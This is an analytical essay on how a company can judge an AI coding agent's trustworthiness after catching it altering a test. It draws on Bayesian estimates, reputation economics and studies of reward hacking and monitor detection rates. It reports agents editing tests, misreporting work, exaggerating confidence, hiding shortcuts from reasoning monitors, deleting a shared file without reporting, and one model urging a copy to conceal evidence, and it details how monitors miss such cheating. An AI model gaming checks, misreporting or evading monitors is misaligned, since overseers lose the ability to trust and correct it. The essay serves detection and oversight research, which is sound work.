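In Sobel's setting, a friend has no reason to lie, so a single exposed lie shows that the adviser is an enemy. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies firms rather than advisers, and its model helps show when one event should change belief that much. It treats a firm's reputation as the market's belief about the quality of its products. Quality depends on the firm's past investment, so it can improve or decline.

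Customers may learn about a firm mainly from bad news, such as an accident that only a poor product could cause. In the extreme case, one accident reduces the firm's reputation to nothing, while each month without one raises it a little. If customers instead learn mainly from good news, such as a breakthrough that only an excellent product could achieve, one breakthrough convinces them that the product is excellent, and each month without one slightly lowers the firm's reputation.

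Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also find that a firm has the most reason to invest in quality while its reputation is low if customers learn from good news, and while its reputation is high if they learn from bad news, because it then has the most to lose. For an AI agent, these incentives apply mainly to the developer, since a model with fixed weights does not improve itself to win back customers.

At the rates in the table, a strategic agent is ten times as likely as an honest one to alter a test, so the altered test is fairly weak evidence that the agent is strategic. It would be conclusive only if honest agents never altered tests. The company would have much stronger evidence if it found that the agent altered tests only in projects where nobody read them, because an honest agent's lapses would hardly ever follow that pattern.

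One act of cheating can be strong evidence of dishonesty, but no single repair, however impressive, can show that an agent is honest, because a strategic agent can copy any good deed it expects someone to see.

Not all economists accept, even in theory, that one lapse should identify a seller's type. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, drops the assumption that some sellers are incapable of cheating. Every seller in the model gains by cutting quality once a buyer has trusted it, and sellers differ only in how much good work costs them. In Pei's equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), even the seller with the lowest costs sometimes cuts quality. While buyers are still learning, a seller's reputation depends only on how many times it has done good and bad work, and a seller that loses some of its reputation by cutting quality can rebuild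 it.

That is similar to the tally this argument began with. Counting cases is a sensible way to judge an agent if the company believes that every available agent is sometimes tempted. But if it believes that some agents are completely reliable and others only pretend to be, the count can badly understate the danger.

### Honesty and ability

The altered test is evidence about the agent's skill as well as its honesty. An agent that could easily have repaired the fault would have had less reason to hide it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) treat honesty and ability as separate unknowns and point out that a single observation can move beliefs about them in opposite directions.

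Suppose an agent is equally likely to be able or weak, and that an able agent can repair 90% of difficult faults and a weak one 50%. Suppose also that after failing, an honest agent always admits it and a dishonest one always alters the test. An admission of failure and an altered test both show the company that the repair failed, so either one lowers the probability that the agent is able from 50% to 17%. The admission also shows that the agent is honest, while the altered test shows that it is dishonest.

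Which old repairs deserve suspicion depends on whether the act is evidence of low ability or of dishonesty. Low ability casts doubt mainly on the difficult repairs, because even an honest agent might have gotten those wrong without noticing. If the agent was dishonest, any repair is in doubt where a false result could have passed for a good one.

Arghal and colleagues also show how a dishonest agent can exploit the distinction. In their game, an AI agent reports high or low confidence before each task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee for every delegated task, even if the task fails. If the user believed that the agent always reported honestly, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report. The agent could then exaggerate its confidence without hurting its reputation for honesty, so honest reporting cannot last as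 an equilibrium.

To see whether a real model behaves this way, the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it how likely it really was to succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reports eliminate 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. Most of that loss remains even if she knows the agent exaggerates, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

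The user in this game sees how the agent performs only when she delegates, which gives the agent another way to protect its record. If it expects to fail, it can report low confidence so that she does the task herself. A clean record on work the agent selected may therefore be a poor guide to its ability, so the company should ask which repairs it turned down or passed back, as well as how it did on those it accepted.

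It would also help to keep a separate record of whether the agent's statements are true. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models firms that announce what they will do before doing it, and customers who see whether each firm has kept its word. The honest firm can choose what to announce but always does it, so when it cannot supply high quality, it can say so without harming its reputation for honesty. The company could likewise compare each of the agent's summaries with the change it describes. "I could not repair this" would count against the agent's ability but in favour of its honesty.

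### Agents that can edit their records

All these calculations assume that the company can see the bad cases as well as the good ones. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) studies a firm that can delete its bad results. The firm is either an honest type that always supplies high quality and deletes nothing, or an opportunistic type that chooses its quality and can erase a bad result at low cost. Customers see only the remaining results and don't know how many are missing.

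In these conditions a record with no bad results proves very little, because both types can have one. Only the length of the record is informative, since an opportunistic firm that keeps erasing results tends to have fewer left. Customers learn slowly from length alone, and they distrust any firm with a short record. Pei shows that when firms can expect to be around for a very long time, even a small share of opportunists can eliminate almost all of what a firm would gain from building a reputation. Online marketplaces seem to have a similar problem. Pei cites research by Nosko and Tadelis, who found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive although a large fraction of customers were dissatisfied.

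An AI agent with permission to change files may be able to delete a log, rewrite a test history or discard a failed attempt. But unlike Pei's customers, the company knows how many tasks it assigned. An opportunist that cheated in 2% of tasks and erased the records of those tasks would need about 510 tasks to produce 500 clean records. If the company keeps its own list of assignments somewhere the agent cannot reach, it will be able to see that ten records are missing. If the agent keeps the only list, the company should give the agent's clean record much less weight than it has in the table.

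### The objection that the starting figures decide everything

A sceptical engineer could object that these results come mostly from invented numbers. The company chose the 89%, 10% and 1% and the three rates of cheating, then presented the resulting 7% chance of strategy as a finding. Other numbers could have produced almost any result.

The objection is largely right about the size of the effect. Suppose the company will commit only to ranges. It keeps the starting probability of an opportunist at 10%, but thinks the starting probability of a strategic agent could be anything from 0.1% to 5%. An honest agent might slip in 0.005% to 0.05% of checked tasks, and a strategic one might cheat in 0.01% to 0.2% of them. After the same 501 checks, the probability of a strategic agent is 0.03% under the most favourable combination of these values and 47% under the least favourable.

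Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, and some deal with it by using the worst case. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can justify, for example "I am 90% confident that this system fails less than once in a thousand uses". Many starting beliefs fit such a statement, so the assessor updates all of them and reports the least favourable result. If that result is acceptable, nobody needs to argue about which starting belief was correct.

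Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out this worst case for software with a given number of successes and failures. Their result improves with every success and gets worse with every failure. However, it has the same problem as assuming that an honest agent never slips. Once the software has failed even once, the worst case places all the belief in very low failure rates at a rate of exactly zero. The observed failure would have been impossible at that rate, so the favourable belief disappears. A company that wants to use the method after detecting cheating therefore has to justify a minimum slip rate for honest agents, which is why the range above starts at 0.005%.

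Salako and Muhammad also warn that the starting belief that gives the worst answer to one question may give a mild answer to another. The company therefore cannot use one pessimistic set of numbers for every question. For instance, the assumptions that make a strategic agent look most likely may make an opportunist look less likely than it should.

The company can also use the worst case to see which evidence would settle the argument. Another 500 checks of the kind that the agent can foresee would not lower the 47% much. But if the engineers opened 20 of the old, unchecked repairs and found them all clean, even the worst case would fall to about 1%, provided that a strategic agent cheats in at least 20% of such tasks. If it cheats in only 5% of them, the worst case would still be about 24%, and the company would need to open more. The starting figures matter most when the evidence does not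 separate the types well, and the company can often get better evidence.

A more serious weakness is that the calculations in the table treat each task as an independent test. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens when an assessor doubts this assumption, using a nuclear power plant's protection system as their example. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests if its failures come in clusters.

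Their model adds one number to the failure rate, which is the probability that one failure follows directly after another. If the failure rate is x and this probability is λ, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to the (1 − x)ⁿ that the company used. But an opportunist might cheat in 2% of tasks overall and do it in streaks, with a 90% chance that one act of cheating is followed immediately by another. It would then have a 35% chance of passing 500 checks in a row, compared with 0.004% if the tasks were independent.

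If the company puts this opportunist in its table and changes nothing else, the opportunist's probability after the altered test is about 44% instead of 0.1%. The agent's observed behaviour is the same, but the company no longer assumes that each repair was a fresh test.

Streaks of this kind are quite plausible for an AI agent. A run of repairs may come from one project where the faults are hard and the tests easy to edit, or the agent may misread a standing instruction the same way every time. The 500 checked repairs are much stronger evidence if engineers picked them at random from the whole period than if they were the agent's first 500.

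### Where cheating is common

For some models, an act of cheating should hardly surprise anyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates for the 20 models in Gray Swan's tracker ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The acts are often ones a company would mind. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

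Suppose the company starts with a model's published cheating rate and gives it the same weight as 100 tasks of its own. If its agent runs on Astra, finding cheating in the first task it checks more than doubles the estimate, from 0.8% to 1.8%. If the agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate rises from 62.8% to 63.2%.

The discovery shows that one repair is bad, but it adds almost nothing to what the company already had reason to believe about the agent. A company that uses a model with such a rate should have doubted the model's unchecked repairs before it found the altered test. The same discovery does add information about an agent built on Astra, although even at a rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is 55%.

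The tests repeat each variant only five times, so the published rates have wide margins of error. Faisal estimates a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. These wide margins, and the differences between test tasks and real ones, are reasons to give a published figure less weight than thousands of real checks.

Given these rates, the company's 500 clean checks look more surprising than the one altered test. If cheating were independent from task to task, an agent that cheated at Astra's rate of 0.8% would have less than a 2% chance of passing all 500 checks, and one that cheated at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing even ten. So if a model that cheats often in tests seems never to cheat at work, the company should consider other explanations before it concludes that the agent is honest. The work may offer less temptation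 than the tests do, the agent may recognise when engineers are going to check, or the checks may be missing most of the cheating.

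## Estimating the cheating that was not caught

So far the company has assumed that its checks catch all the cheating in the outputs they cover. Real checks miss some, so the altered test may be the agent's only act of cheating or one of twenty. The company can estimate how many acts it missed if it knows its detection rate, the share of cheating that its checks catch.

Suppose the agent cheated on N of the 1,000 repairs. Suppose also that the checks had the same chance d of catching each case, independently of the others, and that they caught exactly one. The probability of that result is

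N × d × (1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹

because any of the N cases could be the one that came to light, and the checks must have missed all the rest.

The answer also depends on what the company believed about N beforehand. If it has little idea even of the scale, it can give each value of N a weight proportional to 1/N, so that one case starts out ten times as probable as ten. Multiplying by 1/N cancels the first N and leaves d × (1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹. That is also the probability that someone who succeeds with chance d on each try first succeeds on try N, which takes 1/d tries on average. Subtracting the case that the checks caught gives

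expected number missed = 1/d − 1 = (1 − d) ÷ d

The company can instead use a flat prior, which treats every value of N as equally likely. The first N then stays in the expression and gives more weight to larger values of N. The average value of N becomes 2/d − 1, so the expected number missed doubles to 2(1 − d)/d.

| Detection rate | Expected number missed (1/N prior) | Expected number missed (flat prior) | Chance that any one of the other 999 repairs is tainted |
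|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.03% to 0.05% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 33% | 2 | 4 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 0.9% to 1.8% |

These are averages, and the range around them is wide. With a 10% detection rate and the 1/N prior, there is a 10% chance that the checks missed nothing and about a 5% chance that they missed 29 or more cases.

The flat prior is rather pessimistic, since it makes 500 tainted repairs as likely as one. If the company has real evidence about the base rate, it should use that instead. With the Beta(1, 99) prior from the earlier calculation, it would expect about 1.7 missed cases at a detection rate of 50% and about 9 at 10%.

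The detection rate has to cover the whole record, including repairs that nobody opened. If reviewers opened one repair in ten at random and recognised every case of cheating they saw, d is 10%, and all the missed cases are among the 900 repairs they did not open. If they recognised only half the cases they saw, d is 5%, and the expected number missed rises to 19 or 38. A company that opened a single repair and found cheating in it cannot use the formula, because the result would be 999 missed cases or more. The company would know only that it has a serious problem of unknown size.

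### Where the formula goes wrong

The company rarely knows d, and putting an average value into the formula underestimates the number of missed cases. Suppose the company thinks its monitor is equally likely to catch 90% of cheating or 10%. Under the 1/N prior, the formula gives one missed case for the average rate of 50%. But it gives about 0.1 missed cases for the 90% rate and 9 for the 10% rate, which average about 4.6.

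Under the 1/N prior, catching one case does not help the company decide which kind of monitor it has. A single catch is equally probable with either, because there may have been one case and a good monitor, or ten cases and a poor one. Under the flat prior, the catch makes the poor monitor more likely, and the expected number of missed cases rises to about 16.

The formula also assumes that all cheating is equally easy to catch, but the cases that get caught are mostly clumsy. Suppose the checks catch 80% of clumsy cheating and 2% of subtle cheating. If the company measured its detection rate on clumsy examples, it would expect only 0.25 missed cases. If half of the agent's cheating is subtle, the true detection rate is 41% and the estimate should be 1.4. If 90% is subtle, the estimate should be about 9. A strategic agent makes the underestimate worse by cheating mainly where it expects the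 checks to fail.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows how much lower a monitor's detection rate can be for unprompted cheating than for scripted examples. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught all ten scripted examples of two tricks described in its instructions, but only 9 of 14 attempts that an agent had made unprompted.

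Kezendirane then tried a trick that the monitor's instructions did not mention, in which the agent added irrelevant orders to the list and completed them to raise its score. The monitor flagged none of the first 5 examples or the 25 that followed. It usually described the extra work correctly but classified the run as an unfinished task, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. A company that had tested this monitor only on the two familiar tricks would have estimated its detection rate at 100%.

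Cases of cheating often share a cause. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, the model used the engine in none of 5 attempts.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks under loose instructions, but on 1% under strict instructions to stop and report any faulty tests.

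If the agent altered the test because of one sentence in its instructions, the number of other tainted repairs could be close to 199 if that sentence applied to 200 repairs, or zero if it applied only to this one. An estimate of 9 would be badly wrong in both cases. Cases with a shared cause also tend to go undetected together, because a monitor that misses a trick once will probably miss it the next 25 times. The formula works best as a first guess, before the company has looked for a cause that it can trace through other repairs.

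### How evaluators measure detection

Detection rates are hard to measure because the missed cases are unknown. One solution is to run the checks on cases people have already identified, as AISI did in its July 2026 study. The models in that study had to hack simulated computer systems to find hidden strings while following a set of rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. An AI monitor then read each run and labelled both individual actions and the whole run.

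According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI treats these results as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. If the monitor caught only half of them, the true rate for Mythos Preview would be 15.6%, not the measured 7.8%. False alarms would inflate the measured rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs would account for nearly 2 of the 7.8 percentage points, which is one reason AISI's work on reducing false alarms matters.

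AISI's test of its monitor also used only cheating that people had identified, a limitation that is hard to avoid. The monitor may miss a larger share of the cheating that people overlook. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results, but that assurance depends on how well the monitor and the readers detect cheating.

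*ImpossibleBench* avoids this limitation by making the right answer known in advance. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. Any model whose program passed the altered tests must have cheated, whether or not a person could see how. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on repairs to larger, multi-file programs.

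The company's repairs are more like the larger programs. At those detection rates and with the 1/N prior, each case a monitor caught would imply 0.5 to 1.4 missed ones, compared with less than 0.2 on the short problems. But an agent with no honest way to pass may cheat differently from one that cheats to save effort, so the company should not simply copy these rates.

Zhong and colleagues also found that models differ in how they cheat. On repair tasks where a single test was wrong, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while the OpenAI models mostly wrote programs that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass it. If the company searched the record for altered tests after its discovery, it might find most of the cheating by an agent that edits tests but very little of the cheating by an agent that writes such programs. These models are from 2025, but the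 company would face the same difficulty with any agent whose habits it does not know.

A monitor's overall score can hide this sort of variation. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public collections of cheating and honest responses and tested six language models as detectors. The best two classified more than 93% of the responses correctly. But on the two collections in which agents used tools over many steps, the four strongest detectors caught a share of the cheating that was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the rest. The collections also differ in length, subject and how they were labelled, so the number of steps may not fully explain the gap. Even so, a company that uses agents should give little weight to a detection rate measured mostly on single answers.

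The monitor also needs the right records. In one test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 runs from the task description, the transcript and the result. It missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so it was nearly twice as likely to flag an honest run as a dishonest one. With only 40 runs, the exact percentages are uncertain. The transcripts showed what the agents had tried, but checking whether an attempt had affected the result also required the scoring program and its records. The software company would have the same problem if it had kept its agent's transcripts but not the history of its test files.

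### When the written reasoning is silent

Many monitors rely on the model's written reasoning, which often shows no sign of cheating. In AISI's study, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides how much to write before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and even when they acknowledged an action, they often said the rules allowed it.

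A model can stay silent in this way without planning to hide anything. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work with no sign in their reasoning that they planned to deceive. A typical line from that reasoning is "Let me summarize what I've done."

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much less cheating a monitor catches when it can't see the agents' original reasoning. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents, told to look for loopholes, had passed a task's tests without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run looked, with the cut-off set so that it flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the cheating when given the full transcripts, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and 44% when they removed all of the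 agents' comments and left only the actions. At these rates, for every case it caught, the monitor would be expected to miss about 0.2 with the full transcripts and about 1.3 with only the actions.

Training can make the reasoning less informative, even by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

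A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions, and no others, would have caught about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start of this run. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the monitor would have caught 80 of 126 by the end. Its operators would have seen 10% fewer shortcuts and taken this for an improvement, while the number the model didn't mention quadrupled from 11 to 46.

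This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. A detection rate measured on one model version may therefore be wrong for the next. The company should also give little weight to a search of old transcripts for suspicious words if it does not know how the developer trained the model.

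### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Economists who study corporate fraud also need to estimate how many cases nobody found. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) did this by finding a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer examination than the rest.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies. It collapsed after a scandal in late 2001 at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems because they might be blamed for any they missed. Journalists, investors and the companies' own staff also looked harder.

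The researchers compared how often fraud came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Suppose it came to light at 3% of the former and 1% of the latter. If fraud had been equally common in both groups and the closer examination found all of it, the ordinary checks must have caught one case in three:

detection rate = rate of discovery under ordinary checks ÷ rate of discovery under close examination

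Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra attention could not have deterred them. They estimate that the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate depends on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29% for fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to a certain kind of enforcement notice from the US financial regulator. They calculate from the main estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The cases are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

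The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the closer examination found all the fraud. The reason for Andersen's collapse might cast doubt on the first assumption, but Dyck and colleagues tested it with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were worse. The second assumption is unlikely to be exactly true. If the examination found only 80% of the fraud, the ordinary detection rate would be about 26% instead of 33%. Other companies also came under more scrutiny after Enron. Both problems would make the ordinary checks look better than they were, so the 33% estimate is an upper limit on detection.

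At a detection rate of one-third, two cases would be missed for every one caught, though after a single catch the flat prior would put the estimate at four missed cases. There is no reason to expect the same rate for an AI agent, but the software company can use the same method. Suppose its ordinary checks caught one tainted repair in 1,000, and a much closer check of 200 of those repairs, chosen at random, finds three. That suggests about 15 tainted repairs in the whole record and an ordinary detection rate of around 7%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but it would at least be based on the company's own work and cover tricks that its monitor does not recognise.

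### Is visible misconduct reassuring?

If the undetected cases matter most, a system that misbehaves openly might be less worrying than one that seems almost perfect. METR made a similar argument after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, which concealed misbehaviour and cheated so much that METR's estimate of its ability depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating. METR was still reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these tendencies, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

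METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's practices. OpenAI did not train the model against its written reasoning. Such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also monitored the model extensively when its own staff used it, and told METR about the incidents it found. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Some incidents already pointed toward evasion, including a type in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

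The reassuring half of the argument is weaker when only one case has been detected. Suppose the checks catch 90% of open cheating and 5% of hidden cheating. When it cheats, an agent that hides 20% of its cheating is 16 times as likely to do so openly as one that hides 95%. But the company sees only the cases its checks catch, and about 99% of those will be open for the agent that hides 20%, compared with about 49% for the agent that hides 95%. Discovering one open case therefore favours the agent that hides less by a factor of only about 2.

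METR had much more evidence than that, because it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often. A model that hid 95% of its cheating would have had to cheat an implausible amount to leave so many cases unhidden. This is fairly good evidence that the model is bad at hiding ordinary cheating, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch something the model had more reason to hide. METR also relied partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to share, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

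The other half of the argument treats a fall in detected cheating as possible bad news too. The model may be cheating less, or the monitor may be catching a smaller share of the cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 50 cases of cheating by one model version and only 5 by the next, over the same amount of work. The new version may have cheated 10 times, with the monitor still catching half, or 100 times, with the monitor catching one in twenty. The count of 5 fits both explanations equally well, but the monitor missed 5 cases in the first and 95 in the second.

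Google's training run shows that the second explanation is possible even if the model does not plan to deceive. The question now applies to real models, since Cawley reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others. They may well be more honest, but finding out requires measuring the detection rate again for these models. METR argues that for the most serious kinds of evasion, this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

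A customer without that access can still test its own monitor. Before relying on a new version's cleaner record, the company can mix 20 repairs it knows are tainted into the work the monitor reads. If the monitor catches 16 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The planted repairs should include tricks that the monitor's instructions don't describe, and some should come without any written reasoning, because otherwise the test will measure only how well the monitor catches the kind of cheating the company already knew about.

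## Whether cheating on one kind of task predicts cheating on others

Suppose the agent has also written literature summaries for the company's researchers and analysed data on how customers use its products. That work had no tests to alter, but the agent could still have described papers it never opened, or tried several analyses and reported only the one that gave a neat result. The company has to decide whether an altered test is a reason to suspect the agent of cheating in these other ways.

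The agent may have a *local habit* of cheating only under particular conditions, such as when a program scores the work and an honest solution is hard to find. Its rate of cheating should then change sharply from one type of task to another. Or it may have a *general disposition* to settle for the appearance of success. It would then cheat on summaries too, in whatever ways summaries allow, and models that cheat a lot on one type of task should tend to cheat a lot on others.

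The altered test doesn't show whether the agent has a local habit of cheating on repairs or a general disposition to cheat, because either would make it more likely. Leaving aside the 500 earlier checks, suppose the company starts with a 90% probability that the agent is honest, 8% that it has the local habit, and 2% that it has the general disposition. An honest agent cheats on 0.1% of tasks. The local habit raises this to 5% on repairs only, and the general disposition raises it to 5% on all tasks. After the altered test, the probability is about 15% that the agent is honest, 68% that it has the local habit, and 17% that it has the general disposition. The expected rate of cheating rises from 0.6% to about 4% on repairs, and from 0.2% to 0.9% on summaries.

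The summaries therefore deserve more suspicion than before, but much less than the repairs. If the company checks 50 summaries thoroughly and finds no cheating, the probability of a general disposition to cheat falls from 17% to less than 2%. Checking 50 more repairs would not help distinguish the two explanations, because the expected rate of cheating on repairs is the same under both.

The answer depends on the company's starting belief that a local habit is four times as likely as a general disposition. Research on how cheating varies and spreads can help the company judge whether that belief is reasonable.

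### How much the rate changes with the task

Cheating rates differ widely between tasks, as we would expect if cheating were a habit limited to certain kinds of task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR's finding that frontier models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap within one model. In one version of ImpossibleBench, they changed the expected answer in a single test in each task, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing large programs, but on only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. GPT-5 also had more tools for the repairs, so the type of problem may not explain the whole difference.

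How often models cheated also depended on the conditions. On another set of impossible repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but 9% when Zhong and colleagues let it stop and ask for human help. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing programs that detected the tests.

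GPT-5 cheated much less when it had another way to finish, so it seems to have cheated largely because it had to submit something that passed. A general preference for false success would not easily explain this difference.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to the company's data analyses. It gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain an optional shortcut. Judges classed 82.5% of the solutions as cheating on a task with overlapping entities in the data, 72.5% on one with near-duplicate records, and 16.3% on a classification task whose data had no real pattern. So even within data analysis, a clean record on one type of task may not be good evidence of honest work on another.

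A low rate can also mean that the agent did very little. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*, 20.8%, but more than half of its runs produced no experimental results. Among the runs that produced results, its rate was 46.8%.

### Hard tasks and impossible ones

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. Gui had removed the official fixes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. Some of the actions Gui counts, such as listing installed software packages, could be ordinary engineering work, so the totals may be too high.

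In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games so that a program could record exactly when a model used one. They made three puzzles progressively harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game. Most of the five models they tested cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with models cheating more often on impossible versions of *easy* tasks. These results are compatible because no honest solution will pass in ImpossibleBench, however easy the original task was, and a model may need to understand less of the program to cheat on an easy one. The chance of cheating seems to depend on how much harder it is to succeed honestly than to take the shortcut.

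The company's agent may therefore have been more likely to cheat on a simple repair with a faulty test than on a difficult one with sound tests, so the hardest repairs are not always the most suspect.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash against a human opponent

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that instructions did very little to stop Gemini 3.5 Flash from cheating on puzzles, but that most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. Someone who saw only the puzzle results could easily have concluded that the model would cheat at anything.

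Research on a related model suggests one explanation for the change in behaviour. The essay cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats a test environment as a puzzle that calls for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. Both interpretations are less plausible when the opponent is human. But a human might also notice the cheating, so the change does not prove that the model was trying to be fair.

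Some opponents may not have this effect. In Roth and colleagues' two-player games, where the opponent was another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the opponent's private instructions in 34.3% of sessions and tampered with what the opponent saw in 31.4%. When it played alone, it used loopholes in only 7% to 8% of sessions. The solo sessions had different loopholes, so the opponent may not have caused the increase.

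The company's agent altered the test during automated work, when it wasn't interacting with a person. If the agent resembles Gemini 3.5 Flash, that cheating may be only weak evidence about whether to trust a summary it wrote in conversation with a researcher.

### Whether the same models cheat everywhere

Roth and colleagues' results for 12 models do not fit well with the idea that some models have a general disposition to cheat, which would give the same models high cheating rates on every kind of task. In the single-player games, a model could cheat by opening a hidden file containing the solution or by exploiting a bug in the game's code. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file more often than any other model, in 56.3% of sessions, but exploited the bug slightly less often than average. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the file but exploited the bug in 40% of sessions.

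Across the 12 models, the published rates for these two loopholes have a correlation of about 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect correlation. The two loopholes in the two-player games have a higher correlation, about 0.4. Neither figure is precise with so few models. Weaker models may also have triggered some bugs by accident, which would hide a real relationship.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached a different conclusion from a much broader set of behaviours. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and Petrova and Burden argue that a general alignment factor explains much of the variation. Psychologists similarly use general intelligence to explain why people who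 do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

This is evidence for a general disposition, but it concerns differences between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios and Mistral Large 3 passed 42.8%. If some developers train their models for safety more thoroughly than others, that could produce a gap like this across many behaviours. The general factor would therefore help a company choose a model. It is less helpful for deciding which of one model's old outputs to doubt, because the company already knew which model it was using when it found the altered test.

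### Training a model to cheat

To test whether learning to cheat on one task leads to misconduct on others, researchers train a model to cheat and then test it on different tasks. Comparisons between models cannot show whether this happens.

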